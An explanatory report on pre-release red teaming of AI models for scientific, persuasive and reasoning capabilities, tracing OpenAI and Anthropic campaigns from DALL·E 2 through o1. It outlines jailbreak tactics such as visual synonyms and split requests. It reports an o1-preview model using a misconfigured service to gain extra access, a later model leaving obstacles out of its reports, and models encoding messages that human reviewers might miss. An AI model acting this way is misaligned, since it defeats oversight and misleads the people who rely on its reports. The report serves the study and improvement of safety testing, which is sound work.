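# Red teaming for new scientific, persuasive and reasoning capabilities before an AI model is released

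## What red teaming for new capabilities is

Red teaming is the probing of an AI model, by people or by programs, to find the risks it could pose. The practice is older than AI. Military planners and computer-security teams have long appointed a "red" team to play the enemy and look for weak points. OpenAI brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022, according to its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), and it has used outside testers for its main models since.

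Red teaming for new capabilities focuses on what a model can do that earlier models could not do or did badly. It complements capability evaluation, which uses repeatable tests to measure how well a model performs a defined kind of task. These tests are usually benchmarks, fixed sets of scored tasks that let evaluators compare new models with earlier ones.

### Abilities without a test

People can only write a benchmark for an ability they have thought of, so a model that improves sharply may have new abilities that no benchmark tests. Recent improvements have been sharp. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning in unfamiliar settings, and the later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to dientuungdung.vn's *OpenAI tuyên bố kỷ nguyên AGI với GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then beat GPT-6 Astra by nine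 percentage points on a test of scientific work at a computer.

Even tests written with future models in mind can become too easy sooner than experts expect. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that leading mathematicians expected to stay too hard for AI models for several years. Models solved under 2% of the problems when the set appeared. A couple of months later OpenAI's o3 solved 25.2%, and GPT-6 Astra has since reached about 98% on the hardest tier. A score that high shows that the model's ability has outgrown the test, but not by how much.

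An ability that nobody had listed is worse for a developer. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes two such abilities. Human testers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in schemes such as Base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits. OpenAI then built evaluations of whether one model could encrypt or compress a message and another could read it. Testers also found that GPT-4o, a model that holds spoken conversations, sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice, and OpenAI then built evaluations to detect this. Ahmad and colleagues recommend human testers when no reliable benchmark exists and the developer has too little experience of the system to know what a good one would measure.

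Exploration also misses some risks. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) concludes that current work covers a narrow range of risks: those that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about or that have caused public controversy. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists as a limitation in its *Risk Report* (2026) that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, interpreted the biology results for Anthropic's November 2026 model as another modest improvement. He expects a step change in some later model, and wrote: "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

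Testers can't explore everything, so they need a threat model to choose where to look. A threat model is a stated account of who could cause what harm to whom, by what route, with the model's help. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes threat modelling as iterative work, usually done in consultation with experts in the relevant field. In Grey and Segerie's example, a threat model leads testers to examine a chain of events in which the model uses security flaws to gain computing power, copies itself to other machines and evades detection, rather than just asking whether it can write malicious code, which is easy to score.

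### Three questions before release

A test before release may check what the model can do, what it tends to do, or whether its safeguards hold. Grey and Segerie call the distinction between the first two the most fundamental in the field. For example, a model may be able to write malicious code but never do so unless specifically asked, so its coding skill and its tendency to write such code have to be tested separately.

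A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use or behaviour, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring or account bans, but it does not make the underlying model less capable. For example, the two versions in Anthropic's latest release, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, share one underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable's filters block most biology research tasks, and an older model answers instead. Organisations that pass a verification programme get Mythos, which has looser filters. A biologist who tested only Fable would badly underestimate what the shared model can do.

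The three answers can also move in different directions from one model to the next, so a single safety score could hide important changes. Developers report them in a system card, the document they publish with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes passages from the GPT-6.2 card that show this. Capability rose, and GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Tendencies stayed roughly level with those of GPT-6 Astra on most tests, but the new model more often left known obstacles out of its reports on its own work. On safeguards, OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's protections) had worsened, and adjusted the model's refusals in response.

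The High threshold comes from OpenAI's frontier safety framework. Such a framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when one appears. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a system that reaches High capability to have sufficient safeguards before release. OpenAI must therefore assess a model's capabilities and its safeguards separately, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for the life sciences, has a part for each. The testing company Gray Swan divides its public results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in a similar way, covering how people could misuse AI, how well safeguards hold and how AI agents behave at work.

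### One model, three sets of testers

A hypothetical example shows why one team with one copy of the model cannot answer all three questions. Suppose a developer notices during training that its new model has become good at planning laboratory work. The previous model could answer questions about biology, while the new one can take a goal, plan two weeks of steps, list what to order and work out why a cell culture died. The developer's only biology benchmark is multiple-choice, and both models score near the top.

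To learn what the model can do, the developer needs working biologists. Each brings a procedure from her own lab work, including the steps where beginners usually fail, and judges whether the model's plan would succeed. She should test a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to answer every request, because the version meant for customers will refuse some requests, and a refusal can be mistaken for inability. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such an exercise, which the company arranged for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks. Experts tried their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help a novice and how much it would help an expert like themselves.

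Testing an unprotected model from early in training would work less well. Developers save snapshots during training, each a version of the model at one point in the process. Ahmad and colleagues warn that models that have not yet had post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, are harder to use and generally do not show their full capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on tests before release therefore places tests of maximum capability after the model has learned to follow instructions and before safeguards are added. Early snapshots are still useful as a warning. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran dangerous-capability tests on two partly trained snapshots as well as the final one, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

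The biologists also have to try to bring out the best performance the model is capable of, through prompting, tools or extra training. This is called elicitation. Without it, a low score is hard to interpret because, as Grey and Segerie stress, a test can prove that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one. The threat model determines how far elicitation should go. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to picture a particular adversary, such as somebody who has stolen the model but lacks the computing power to retrain it extensively, instead of one with unlimited resources.

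Even if the plans turn out to be good, the developer still does not know whether they matter, since a determined amateur might have found the same steps in a textbook. The developer also needs to know the uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with the model than with the other resources available. If somebody mends a bicycle in fifty minutes with a chatbot and in an hour with a repair video, the uplift is ten minutes. Measuring uplift properly takes a controlled trial, in which one group has the model and another has, say, only web search. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises current red teaming for ending exercises as soon as harmful text appears and for rarely reporting a baseline of what motivated people could do with ordinary tools. This criticism is fair when developers use the results as evidence of danger, but it applies less to early exploration, which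 aims to find out whether an ability exists.

Testing a model's tendencies requires different people from testing its capabilities. Researchers who study model behaviour give the model hundreds of ordinary planning tasks, which need not involve anything dangerous. They check whether it marks a doubtful quantity as a guess, drops a safety check to meet a deadline, or mentions a failed run in its final report. They need the version that the developer intends to release, since the training that removes refusals may alter the habits under study. They will still want to consult a biologist because, as Grey and Segerie point out, truthfulness combines a capability (knowing the facts) with a tendency (reporting them honestly). A model whose plans contain fewer falsehoods may simply know more biology.

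Testing the safeguards requires people who are skilled at getting around them. They pose as students, split a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces or bury it in a long document. Little of this requires knowledge of biology, although an expert must judge whether an answer that gets past the safeguards would help an attacker. These testers need the whole product, with its filters and account monitoring switched on. Before release they can get only an approximation of it. Ahmad and colleagues note that a version with safeguards in place may still lack the policy enforcement and detection systems that operate once the public has access.

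Testing the wrong version produces falsely reassuring or alarming results. Biologists who test the product with its safeguards on may report that the model cannot plan the work when it only refused to. Jailbreakers who get harmful answers from a helpful-only model have not bypassed any safeguards, because that version is not trained to refuse.

### How the term changed between 2024 and 2025

All three groups in the invented case might call their work red teaming, but whether others would agree depends on the year. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of industry cases and research, found that red-teaming exercises differed in their purpose, what they tested, their setting and the decisions they informed, and that their purpose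 was often vague. The survey described the term as useful as a broad label for many activities, but warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater".

OpenAI used the term "red teaming" broadly in November 2024, when Ahmad and colleagues gave four goals for external red teaming: discovering novel risks, stress-testing protections, bringing in expert knowledge and getting an independent assessment. A year later, in its post on external testing, OpenAI described subject-matter expert probing, in which experts try tasks from their own field on the model and rate its help in a structured survey. OpenAI called this "different from red teaming, which aims to stress test specific safeguards".

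In the 2024 paper, one example of external red teaming was scientists examining how well the o1 models could develop biological experiment protocols. The 2025 post used a different label for much the same work, in which biology experts tried their own scenarios on GPT-5.

The narrower sense has since become common. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), about an OpenAI program that attacks other models, says red teaming aims to find as many ways as possible to break or hijack a system. Anthropic's red teaming of Claude Fable 5 consisted of more than 1,000 hours of security experts trying to break its protections, according to VnEconomy's *Anthropic công bố mô hình AI thuộc dòng Mythos*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI also uses the word for teams of its own models that try to escape from its sealed training systems. The broad sense is still in use. *International AI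 Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines red teaming as a systematic search for "vulnerabilities, limitations, or potential for misuse".

The difference matters when reading a system card, because a thousand hours of red teaming in the narrow sense may be good evidence about a model's filters but no evidence about what the model can do in a laboratory. In this report, the term covers both open exploration and attacks on safeguards, and each exercise is identified as one or the other.

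### Why science, persuasion and reasoning

Scientific ability is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. The same steps for growing a virus may help a vaccine laboratory or an attacker. A developer who removes the skill to eliminate the danger also loses much of the model's value. OpenAI expects some of AI's most transformative benefits to come from science, engineering and research, including from capabilities it tracks as dangerous.

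Bengio and colleagues define persuasion as using communication to change someone's beliefs, including through rational argument. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning. A laboratory plan can be judged on paper, but an argument persuades only if it changes someone's mind, so testing persuasion directly requires human participants. Developers disagree about where persuasion belongs, and OpenAI has handled it outside its framework since April 2025.

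Reasoning, meaning working through intermediate steps before giving an answer, improves a model's other capabilities. One change in training that improves reasoning may make a model better at planning experiments, building arguments and finding flaws in software, and each of those gains may need its own test. Better reasoning also makes testing harder. Ahmad and colleagues expect that people will need more and more specialist knowledge to judge how risky an output is, and a model that reasons well may also realize that it is being tested.

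## How a campaign before release is planned, 2022 to 2024

### The first campaigns

OpenAI ran outside testing campaigns for more than two years before it published a method for them. A campaign is an organised round of tests on a particular model or risk. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers in February 2022 to look for flaws in DALL·E 2. Testers found that "visual synonyms", innocent words that stand in for forbidden ones, could get past the defences against sexual images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives the example of asking for "red liquid" instead of blood.

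OpenAI also followed the researchers' advice to limit the first release to people it trusted. About 400 people had access at first, for non-commercial use only. By May, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), they had made over 3 million images and the company was ready to admit up to 1,000 new people a week. OpenAI had been less careful with GPT-3, an earlier text generator, giving selected commercial customers access while scholars were still testing it for bias.

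OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting experts to test it the same month. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that more than 50 took part. They came mainly from thirteen fields, including chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, economics and healthcare. They explored the model freely and also attacked its safeguards. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for *OpenAI's red team* in the Financial Times. The experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If the experts were spread evenly, each field had about four people and a total of 40 to 150 hours of testing.

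The science testers looked at nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. It mostly gathered public but hard-to-find information and explained it in terms a non-expert could follow. OpenAI concluded that it would most help people without scientific training. But many answers were too vague to use, longer answers contained more errors, and the testers could not get the model to design new biochemical substances. The comparison with search engines was an early but weak attempt to measure uplift, because experts did the searching and the people of most concern were novices.

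One tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a chemical catalogue and a program that plans syntheses, and it used them to find purchasable substitutes for a leukaemia drug. OpenAI warned that the same tools could be used to find substitutes for dangerous compounds. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this risk. Andrew White, a chemical engineer on the team, told Murgia that he had used GPT-4 to propose a compound that could act as a chemical weapon.

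From their own reading of the texts, red teamers who tested persuasion judged that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. OpenAI also cited studies of written appeals, but those studies had used GPT-3.

The Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new machines and gather resources without help. It gave the model a simple program for running code and tasks such as setting up a language model on a new server. GPT-4 failed at the overall task. However, the centre could not give the model extra training for it and did not have access to the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI said that judging the released model reliably would require both the extra training and tests of that version.

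OpenAI also admitted a bias in its choice of testers. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and advanced education or industry experience, and the company thought its recruiting had probably favoured the risks that worry academics and AI firms. Murgia's interviews support this. The only African tester, a Nairobi lawyer named Boru Gollo, found the model's answers about some groups prejudiced. Roya Pakzad, who tested in English and Farsi, found more invented names, numbers and events in Farsi. OpenAI recruited more widely for GPT-4o in 2024. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers took part, who spoke 45 languages between them and came from 29 countries. They tested several snapshots of the model in four phases from March to June.

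Anthropic focused on one field in depth, spending more than 150 hours over six months in 2023 with biosecurity experts, who explored what its model could do and learned to jailbreak it when it refused to answer. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes how they started from threat models, asking what information is dangerous, how somebody would combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be. A single alarming answer was weak evidence of danger, because an attacker would usually need many correct pieces of information in a row.

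The experts found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers. This was rare in most areas but more common in some, and larger models did better. Anthropic thought the danger was small at the time but might become real within two to three years. It reported that changes in training and filters on answers reduced the danger substantially. It published no scores because it considered the details too sensitive, so outsiders cannot check the forecast against the data.

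Anthropic also planned to measure how much faster people could work towards harm with a model than with a search engine. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk* later described small controlled studies of this sort. In one, the latest model gave novices some uplift, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. The experts who probed the model disagreed about how much it had improved.

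### Choosing where to look

In November 2024 Ahmad and colleagues set out the method that OpenAI had arrived at. Planning starts inside the company, because its staff see the first test scores and know what the training was meant to improve. They choose the areas to test, which the paper calls domains, from four inputs:

- early evaluation results that suggest where the model has become more capable
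- content that has caused trouble under the company's policies before
- the uses that people are likely to make of the system
- the context of the release, which might include, say, an election a month later

To choose what to test in GPT-4, OpenAI had mentioned mainly past problems and growing user interest. Both steer testing toward risks that somebody has already noticed. Early test scores are most likely to reveal a new capability, but only if an existing test measures something close enough to it. Outside experts join once the company has a first list of areas to test, and they may add to it or narrow it.

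Each domain should come with a starting hypothesis that answers the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For a model that writes laboratory procedures, one hypothesis is that a procedure with a wrong quantity could poison a student. Another is that an attacker who could not have written the procedure alone could use it to poison the public deliberately. These risks need different testers, even if the model and the procedure are the same. A laboratory safety officer should test for the risk to the student, using ordinary requests, while someone who knows how real attacks have failed should test for the risk from the attacker.

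The hypotheses lead to motivating questions for testers to answer. For the natural sciences, Ahmad and colleagues suggest two. The first is what the model can now do, and where this changes the risk in terms of speed, accuracy, efficiency, cost or the expertise a person needs. The second is what the model cannot do, and where that would be dangerous if people relied on it for something important. Testers in the GPT-4 campaign had found answers to both: the model saved hours of research, but it also gave wrong instructions in persuasive prose.

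For persuasion, testers should ask whether the model is better at making persuasive arguments about sensitive topics, and more able or willing to form emotional attachments. Both questions require a comparison, so testers need access to the previous model. Without it, they can report that an argument is good but not whether the new model argues better than the old one.

A plan should also record what the developer decided to leave out and why. OpenAI did not test DALL·E 3 for self-replication or the use of other software because it judged that an image generator hardly changes those risks. Giving the reason makes the omission easier to notice and lets readers dispute it. Developers' safety frameworks, which began to appear in 2023, provided formal criteria for which capabilities to track.

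### Choosing the testers and the version they test

Developers choose testers to suit the domains being tested. OpenAI prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, and misleading images and bias for DALL·E 3, so the two campaigns needed different people. Testers may be individual specialists, academic groups or companies that sell red teaming, and a developer can also offer public prizes. Ahmad and colleagues consider testers' languages, location, age, gender and education as well as their profession. The developer's own staff can do early exploratory testing, and they can replace outside testers where outside access would raise legal problems or expose trade secrets.

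The developer then has to decide which version each group will use. Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access.

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model or snapshot without safeguards | Which abilities are emerging, early enough to influence later training | Hard to use, may understate ability, and may take extra engineering to provide |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | How well refusals work, and what post-training has added | Less protection than the public version will have |
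| Unreleased model with safeguards in the model and around it | How well filters and refusals work together | May lack account enforcement and the systems that detect misuse |
| Released product | How everything works together, including connected tools | The public already has access |

Testing an early version leaves time to act on the findings, but a later version is closer to what the public will use. If the developer retrains the model after an early test, the findings may no longer apply. OpenAI found the unrefined base version of GPT-4 too difficult for domain experts to use effectively, so the campaign concentrated on a version trained enough to follow instructions but with few safeguards. That version falls between the first two rows of the table.

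### Instructions, interfaces and records

Testers receive a description of the model, its known limits and its safeguards, and guidance on what to look at and how to report their findings. Open instructions let them explore freely, which suits a search for unknown risks. Structured instructions fix the domain, the threat model and the form of the results in advance, which makes results comparable but steers testers away from anything the planners did not foresee.

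Giving testers freedom does not guarantee variety, though. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 survey by Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, describes paid members of the public who had limited time to provoke harmful answers. Some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Feffer and his colleagues found no case in which a large public group had both open instructions and ample time, and they thought such a group might explore more widely.

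The interface also affects what testers find. Through an API, which lets one program call another, they can send thousands of prompts automatically. An ordinary chat window shows them what a customer would see. OpenAI has also built platforms that display several answers to one prompt side by side, along with questions for testers to answer, which makes comparison quicker but gives them less freedom to explore.

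For each finding, a tester normally records the prompt and the answer, or the whole conversation, names the category of harm, and rates the risk, either as low, medium or high or on a numbered scale. Ahmad and colleagues also ask testers to note how they chose the rating. Without these notes, a developer cannot tell whether two experts who rated the same answer differently disagreed about the chemistry or about how much an amateur knows. Records become harder to keep when the model works through long conversations or operates other software, because no single answer contains the problem.

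### From findings to repeatable tests

Once the reports are in, staff compare each finding with the company's existing policies. Some answers plainly break a rule, but when no rule covers an answer, the company has to write one or decide what the model should do instead. GPT-4o's unprompted imitation of a user's voice was partly a fraud risk and partly just a product fault, since the assistant was supposed to keep to its preset voices.

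Expert time is expensive and each new model needs testing again, so OpenAI tries to turn findings into automatic tests. A finding can suggest a new subject for measurement, as GPT-4's skill with encoded text did. If one model can write text that people cannot read at a glance, and a second model can read it, the two could exchange messages that a human reviewer would miss. This is easy to test automatically, because a program can compare the second model's decoded text with the original.

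Testers of DALL·E 3 had found gaps involving misleading images, sexual images and self-harm. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI started with the testers' prompts and had GPT-4 write many more of the same kind. In ChatGPT, a language model rewrites each request before passing it to the image generator. A classifier, also built on GPT-4, checked whether this model had refused each request or rewritten it enough to comply with the policy. OpenAI could run the test on every new version at little cost.

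The usefulness of a repeatable test depends on the examples in it. OpenAI measured its filter for sexual images on several sets of pictures, using a score on which 100 means perfect separation of acceptable from unacceptable images and 50 means chance. The first filter scored 98.4 on a set labelled "redteam2" but only 63.7 on images from early users. Better training data and settings raised the second score to 85.1, according to the DALL·E 3 card. If "redteam2" contains red teamers' examples, as its name seems to suggest, testing on those alone would have made the filter look nearly finished.

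### An invented campaign

Suppose a developer's half-trained model scores 64% on an in-house test of experiment planning, compared with 31% for its predecessor. Its scores in law, programming, persuasion and general knowledge are within two points of its predecessor's.

Staff spend a week with the model and find that most of the gain is in troubleshooting. It names the likely cause of a failed experiment from a description and suggests a check to confirm it. Staff write down two hypotheses about how the model could cause harm. It might endanger the public by helping someone with harmful intent and no training get past failures that would otherwise have stopped them. A student might also follow a fluent plan that omits a safety step and injure themselves or people working nearby.

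The developer recruits six laboratory scientists, a safety officer and a biosecurity specialist. Where scores have stayed flat, it reruns the existing tests on each snapshot. But planning is a general skill, and the model might have improved at it in areas that no test covers, so the developer also hires a fraud investigator and a logistics manager and gives them open-ended instructions. Four jailbreak specialists will join later. At 30 hours each, the fourteen testers will work 420 hours, which would cost $42,000 at the rate most of Murgia's interviewees reported.

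In the first two weeks, the scientists use a version of the model that follows instructions but hasn't been trained to refuse requests. They explore freely for a week. Then each scientist takes eight harmless procedures from her own work and describes a typical failure of each to both the new model and the old one. The new model identifies the cause in 33 of the 48 cases and the old one in 12. In five cases, the new model's plan lacks a safety step.

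Two chemists rate the same answer 2 and 4 out of 5 for how much it would help a beginner. According to their notes, one assumed that a beginner would notice a colour change halfway through, and the other did not. The developer adds a question about this to the form. Meanwhile, the fraud investigator reports that the model can explain why a scam email got no replies as readily as it can explain why a cell culture died. There was no sign of this in the flat scores, and the developer adds fraud to the list of domains.

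The developer's policy forbids help with weapons but does not mention troubleshooting. After some argument, the developer decides that the model should help with ordinary procedures, must mention the safety steps, and should refuse to troubleshoot work with any agent on a list of dangerous ones. It then retrains the model. The jailbreakers attack the model's refusals in the third week and the complete product, including its filters, in the fourth. They succeed by describing a failed experiment piece by piece in separate conversations, so the developer extends its monitoring to cover an account's whole history.

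Finally, the developer builds its repeatable tests by having a language model write variations on the 48 procedures and the successful jailbreaks. A second model grades the answers, after the scientists have checked a hundred of its grades against their own. The scientists also judge the tested model's answers to 300 laboratory requests, drawn at random from those sent by a small group of trial users, and find that all 300 answers include the necessary safety steps.

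### What a clean result shows

Three hundred clean answers put a limit on how often the model is likely to omit a safety step, though they do not prove that it never does. If it fails on a proportion *p* of such requests, the chance that *n* independent, randomly drawn requests all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be lower.

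If *n* independent random trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate *p* at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. This comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* when *p* is small, using the fact that the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 trials the limit is 1%, and to lower it to 0.1% the scientists would have to read 3,000 answers and find no failures. Even 0.1% may be too high for a popular product. If users sent a million such requests a month, a thousand answers could be faulty.

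This limit applies only to requests like those in the sample. The trial users may have been more careful than the public, and presumably none of them was trying to cause harm. An attacker can also keep trying. If a safeguard fails independently on 1% of attempts, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

Expert probing can't establish such a limit, however many prompts the experts write. A chemist chooses each prompt because she suspects a weakness, and she chooses the next one based on the last answer. Her 300 prompts may be variations on four or five ideas, and if the model handles one variation well, it will probably handle the next. The prompts are not independent, and they are not a random sample from a larger set of requests to which the 1% could apply.

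If 30 of an expert's 300 prompts produce a dangerous answer, the model does not necessarily fail on 10% of users' requests. OpenAI warned that it had picked the examples in the GPT-4 system card to illustrate particular harms, and called for better measurements of how common such behaviour was.

A failed search by experts is still evidence, and often stronger evidence than 300 random requests would give, because most users never go near the dangerous cases. Its strength depends on who searched, for how long, with which version of the model and with what help. GPT-4's testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. This is fair evidence about what a few specialists could do with that model in tens of hours, but much weaker evidence about what a team with months to spend or better tools could do.

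### What the method cannot do

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits of red teaming. Findings go out of date when the model changes. Campaigns cost so much that smaller organisations may be unable to run them at scale. Testers may suffer from having to think like attackers and read harmful material, so the authors recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Written records of successful attacks can help other attackers. Early access to the model may also give testers an unfair advantage over their competitors in research or business.

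Money and careful management can reduce all of these problems. The need for expertise is harder to meet because it grows with the capability under test. To rate a laboratory plan, a tester has to know whether it would work. Some of GPT-4's mistakes were common misconceptions about radioactivity, which any physicist would notice. A stronger model's mistake might lie in a detail that only a few specialists in one technique would question, and other testers might take its correct but unfamiliar suggestions for mistakes. Testers could then overrate a useless plan or dismiss a dangerous one.

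A developer can hire more specialized experts, have several of them judge each answer separately, or test a harmless version of the plan in a laboratory. Each adds time or cost. Ahmad and colleagues hope that automated red teaming will free people to focus on the most valuable areas. But OpenAI acknowledged in the same month that automated attackers often repeat known tricks or invent new ones that do not work, and its research that year tried to correct this by rewarding attacks for being both different and successful. Even a good automated attacker only produces more answers to judge, and it still takes someone who knows the technique, or a laboratory test, to determine whether a novel experimental plan would work.

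Feffer and colleagues were more worried about what happens after the testing. They based their warning about "security theater" partly on six exercises, run by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and at the hacker conference DEF CON. All six found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only half produced public examples of the findings, and the remedies were often described in too little detail for outsiders to tell whether they had worked. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* also notes that a company's own team has a conflict of interest and may never recommend stopping a release, while outsiders who would recommend it usually have no power to stop one.

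A review of 104 research papers on red teaming and jailbreaks found a similar problem in what researchers choose to study. Sixty-nine of the papers dealt only with harms whose seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Just 19 dealt only with harms that nobody would accept in any setting, such as leaks of private data.

Six published cases are too few to show that red teaming never affects a release, and the DALL·E 2 campaign, which was not among them, did affect one. In all six, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The criticism is strongest where a company cites red teaming as proof of safety without saying what the testers did, and the remedy is for the company to disclose it. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for every exercise, covering the version tested, the threat model, the testers and their resources, the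 standard for success and who is responsible for fixing the problems found.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes what Microsoft's red team learned from that work. Written partly in reply to the sceptics, it defends red teaming as a way to imitate real attacks on complete products, which benchmarks of a model alone do not do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects that current efforts concentrate on technical weaknesses in models and neglect much of what people in computer security have learned over decades. It still supports red teaming as a small part of a larger set of tools.

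Ahmad and colleagues cite the "security theater" paper, thank Feffer for his advice, and agree that red teaming is not a panacea. Their method addresses many of Feffer's questions, including those about versions, threat models, testers and records, but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable or who must act on a finding. They acknowledge this in their conclusion and call for "externally specified thresholds" and for accountability when testers discover a risk. OpenAI applied its own thresholds to GPT-4o and, later in 2024, to the o1 models.

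## Testing OpenAI's o1 reasoning models, August to December 2024

OpenAI planned one of its 2024 testing campaigns around a single improvement, the ability of its new o1 models to reason before answering. On 12 September it released o1-preview, an early version, and o1-mini, a faster model that was especially good at programming. The full o1 followed on 5 December. OpenAI wrote in the system cards for both the September models (OpenAI, 2024) and the full o1 (OpenAI, 2024) that outside organisations and individuals had assessed the main risks of the series' "improved reasoning capabilities". Together the cards describe in detail how the company and these outside testers did this work.

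### What changed in o1

GPT-4o and earlier models normally began answering straight away. The o1 models first write a chain of thought, a series of working steps that can be very long. OpenAI trained them to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the successful attempts shape its later behaviour. According to OpenAI, the models learned to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

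Andrew White, the chemical engineer who had tested GPT-4, was also a red teamer for o1-preview. Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* reports his view that chatbots had hardly become more useful for science in the year and a half after GPT-4, and that the o1 series changed that. On the hardest part of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, o1 scored 78%, while scholars with PhDs scored just under 70%.

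OpenAI expected better reasoning to reduce risk in some ways and increase it in others. A model that thinks before it answers can consider the company's safety rules and work out how they apply to an unusual request. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* argues that this makes the model more reliable in situations unlike those in its training. On StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to common jailbreaks, GPT-4o scored 0.22 out of 1 and o1-preview scored 0.84. But a model that plans well and corrects its own errors could also help someone plan an attack, and OpenAI warned of "potential risks that stem from heightened intelligence".

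In one of OpenAI's own tests, an o1-preview model without the usual safety training was supposed to break into a practice computer, but a bug had kept the computer from starting. The model searched the network, found a management service that staff had left open by mistake, and used it to get the answer another way. OpenAI considered this harmless and close to ordinary troubleshooting, but noted that the model, when its goal proved impossible, had gained extra access and used it in an unexpected way. The company thought better reasoning had made such shortcuts more common, though it did not see them again in its hacking tests of the full o1.

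### How the list of domains changed

OpenAI had to choose fields in which better reasoning might matter, because reasoning is not a field with its own experts. Outside red teamers tested o1-preview and o1-mini from early August to mid-September, and the full o1 from October to early December. The two rounds did not cover the same areas, but both combined open exploration with attacks on safeguards, and both gave the red teamers several snapshots from different stages of training.

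| Area | o1-preview and o1-mini | Full o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences | Yes | Not listed |
| International security and attack planning | Yes | Not listed |
| Deceptive alignment (a model only appearing to share its developer's goals) | Yes | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes |
| Content that breaks OpenAI's policies | Yes | Yes |
| AI research and development | Not listed | Yes |

OpenAI gave no reason for the changes. One outside organisation had already tested o1-preview on seven AI research tasks, so that area of testing was not entirely new. Specialists in international security had also written prompts to test whether the September models would help lone attackers, groups or states plan attacks. The models either refused the prompts that the specialists rated most severe or answered them too poorly to help an attacker.

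For the small first round, OpenAI credits five individual red teamers and five organisations, compared with more than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o earlier that year. The December system card credits 45 individuals, including the original five.

### What the scientists found

The scientists who tested o1-preview mostly gave it tasks from their own fields rather than trying to trick it. They recorded what it did well, what it did badly and where its help might be dangerous. An appendix to the September card summarises their findings for six kinds of task. Two concern refusals, and the others are planning biology experiments, planning chemistry experiments, designing DNA and automating chemical synthesis. The appendix gives a written assessment of each, without scores.

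The clearest gain was in biology. The scientists judged o1-preview significantly better than existing models at proposing and explaining laboratory procedures, and its procedures were thorough enough for novices. It was much worse at designing DNA. Without specialised software it made elementary mistakes, and with the software it still needed a lot of human help.

The model wrote plausible chemistry procedures with very misleading safety information. The scientists found that it left out explosion hazards and toxic by-products, suggested unsuitable containers, and failed to warn that a solvent would damage the glassware. OpenAI concluded that people should not rely on the model for physical tasks where a mistake could be dangerous.

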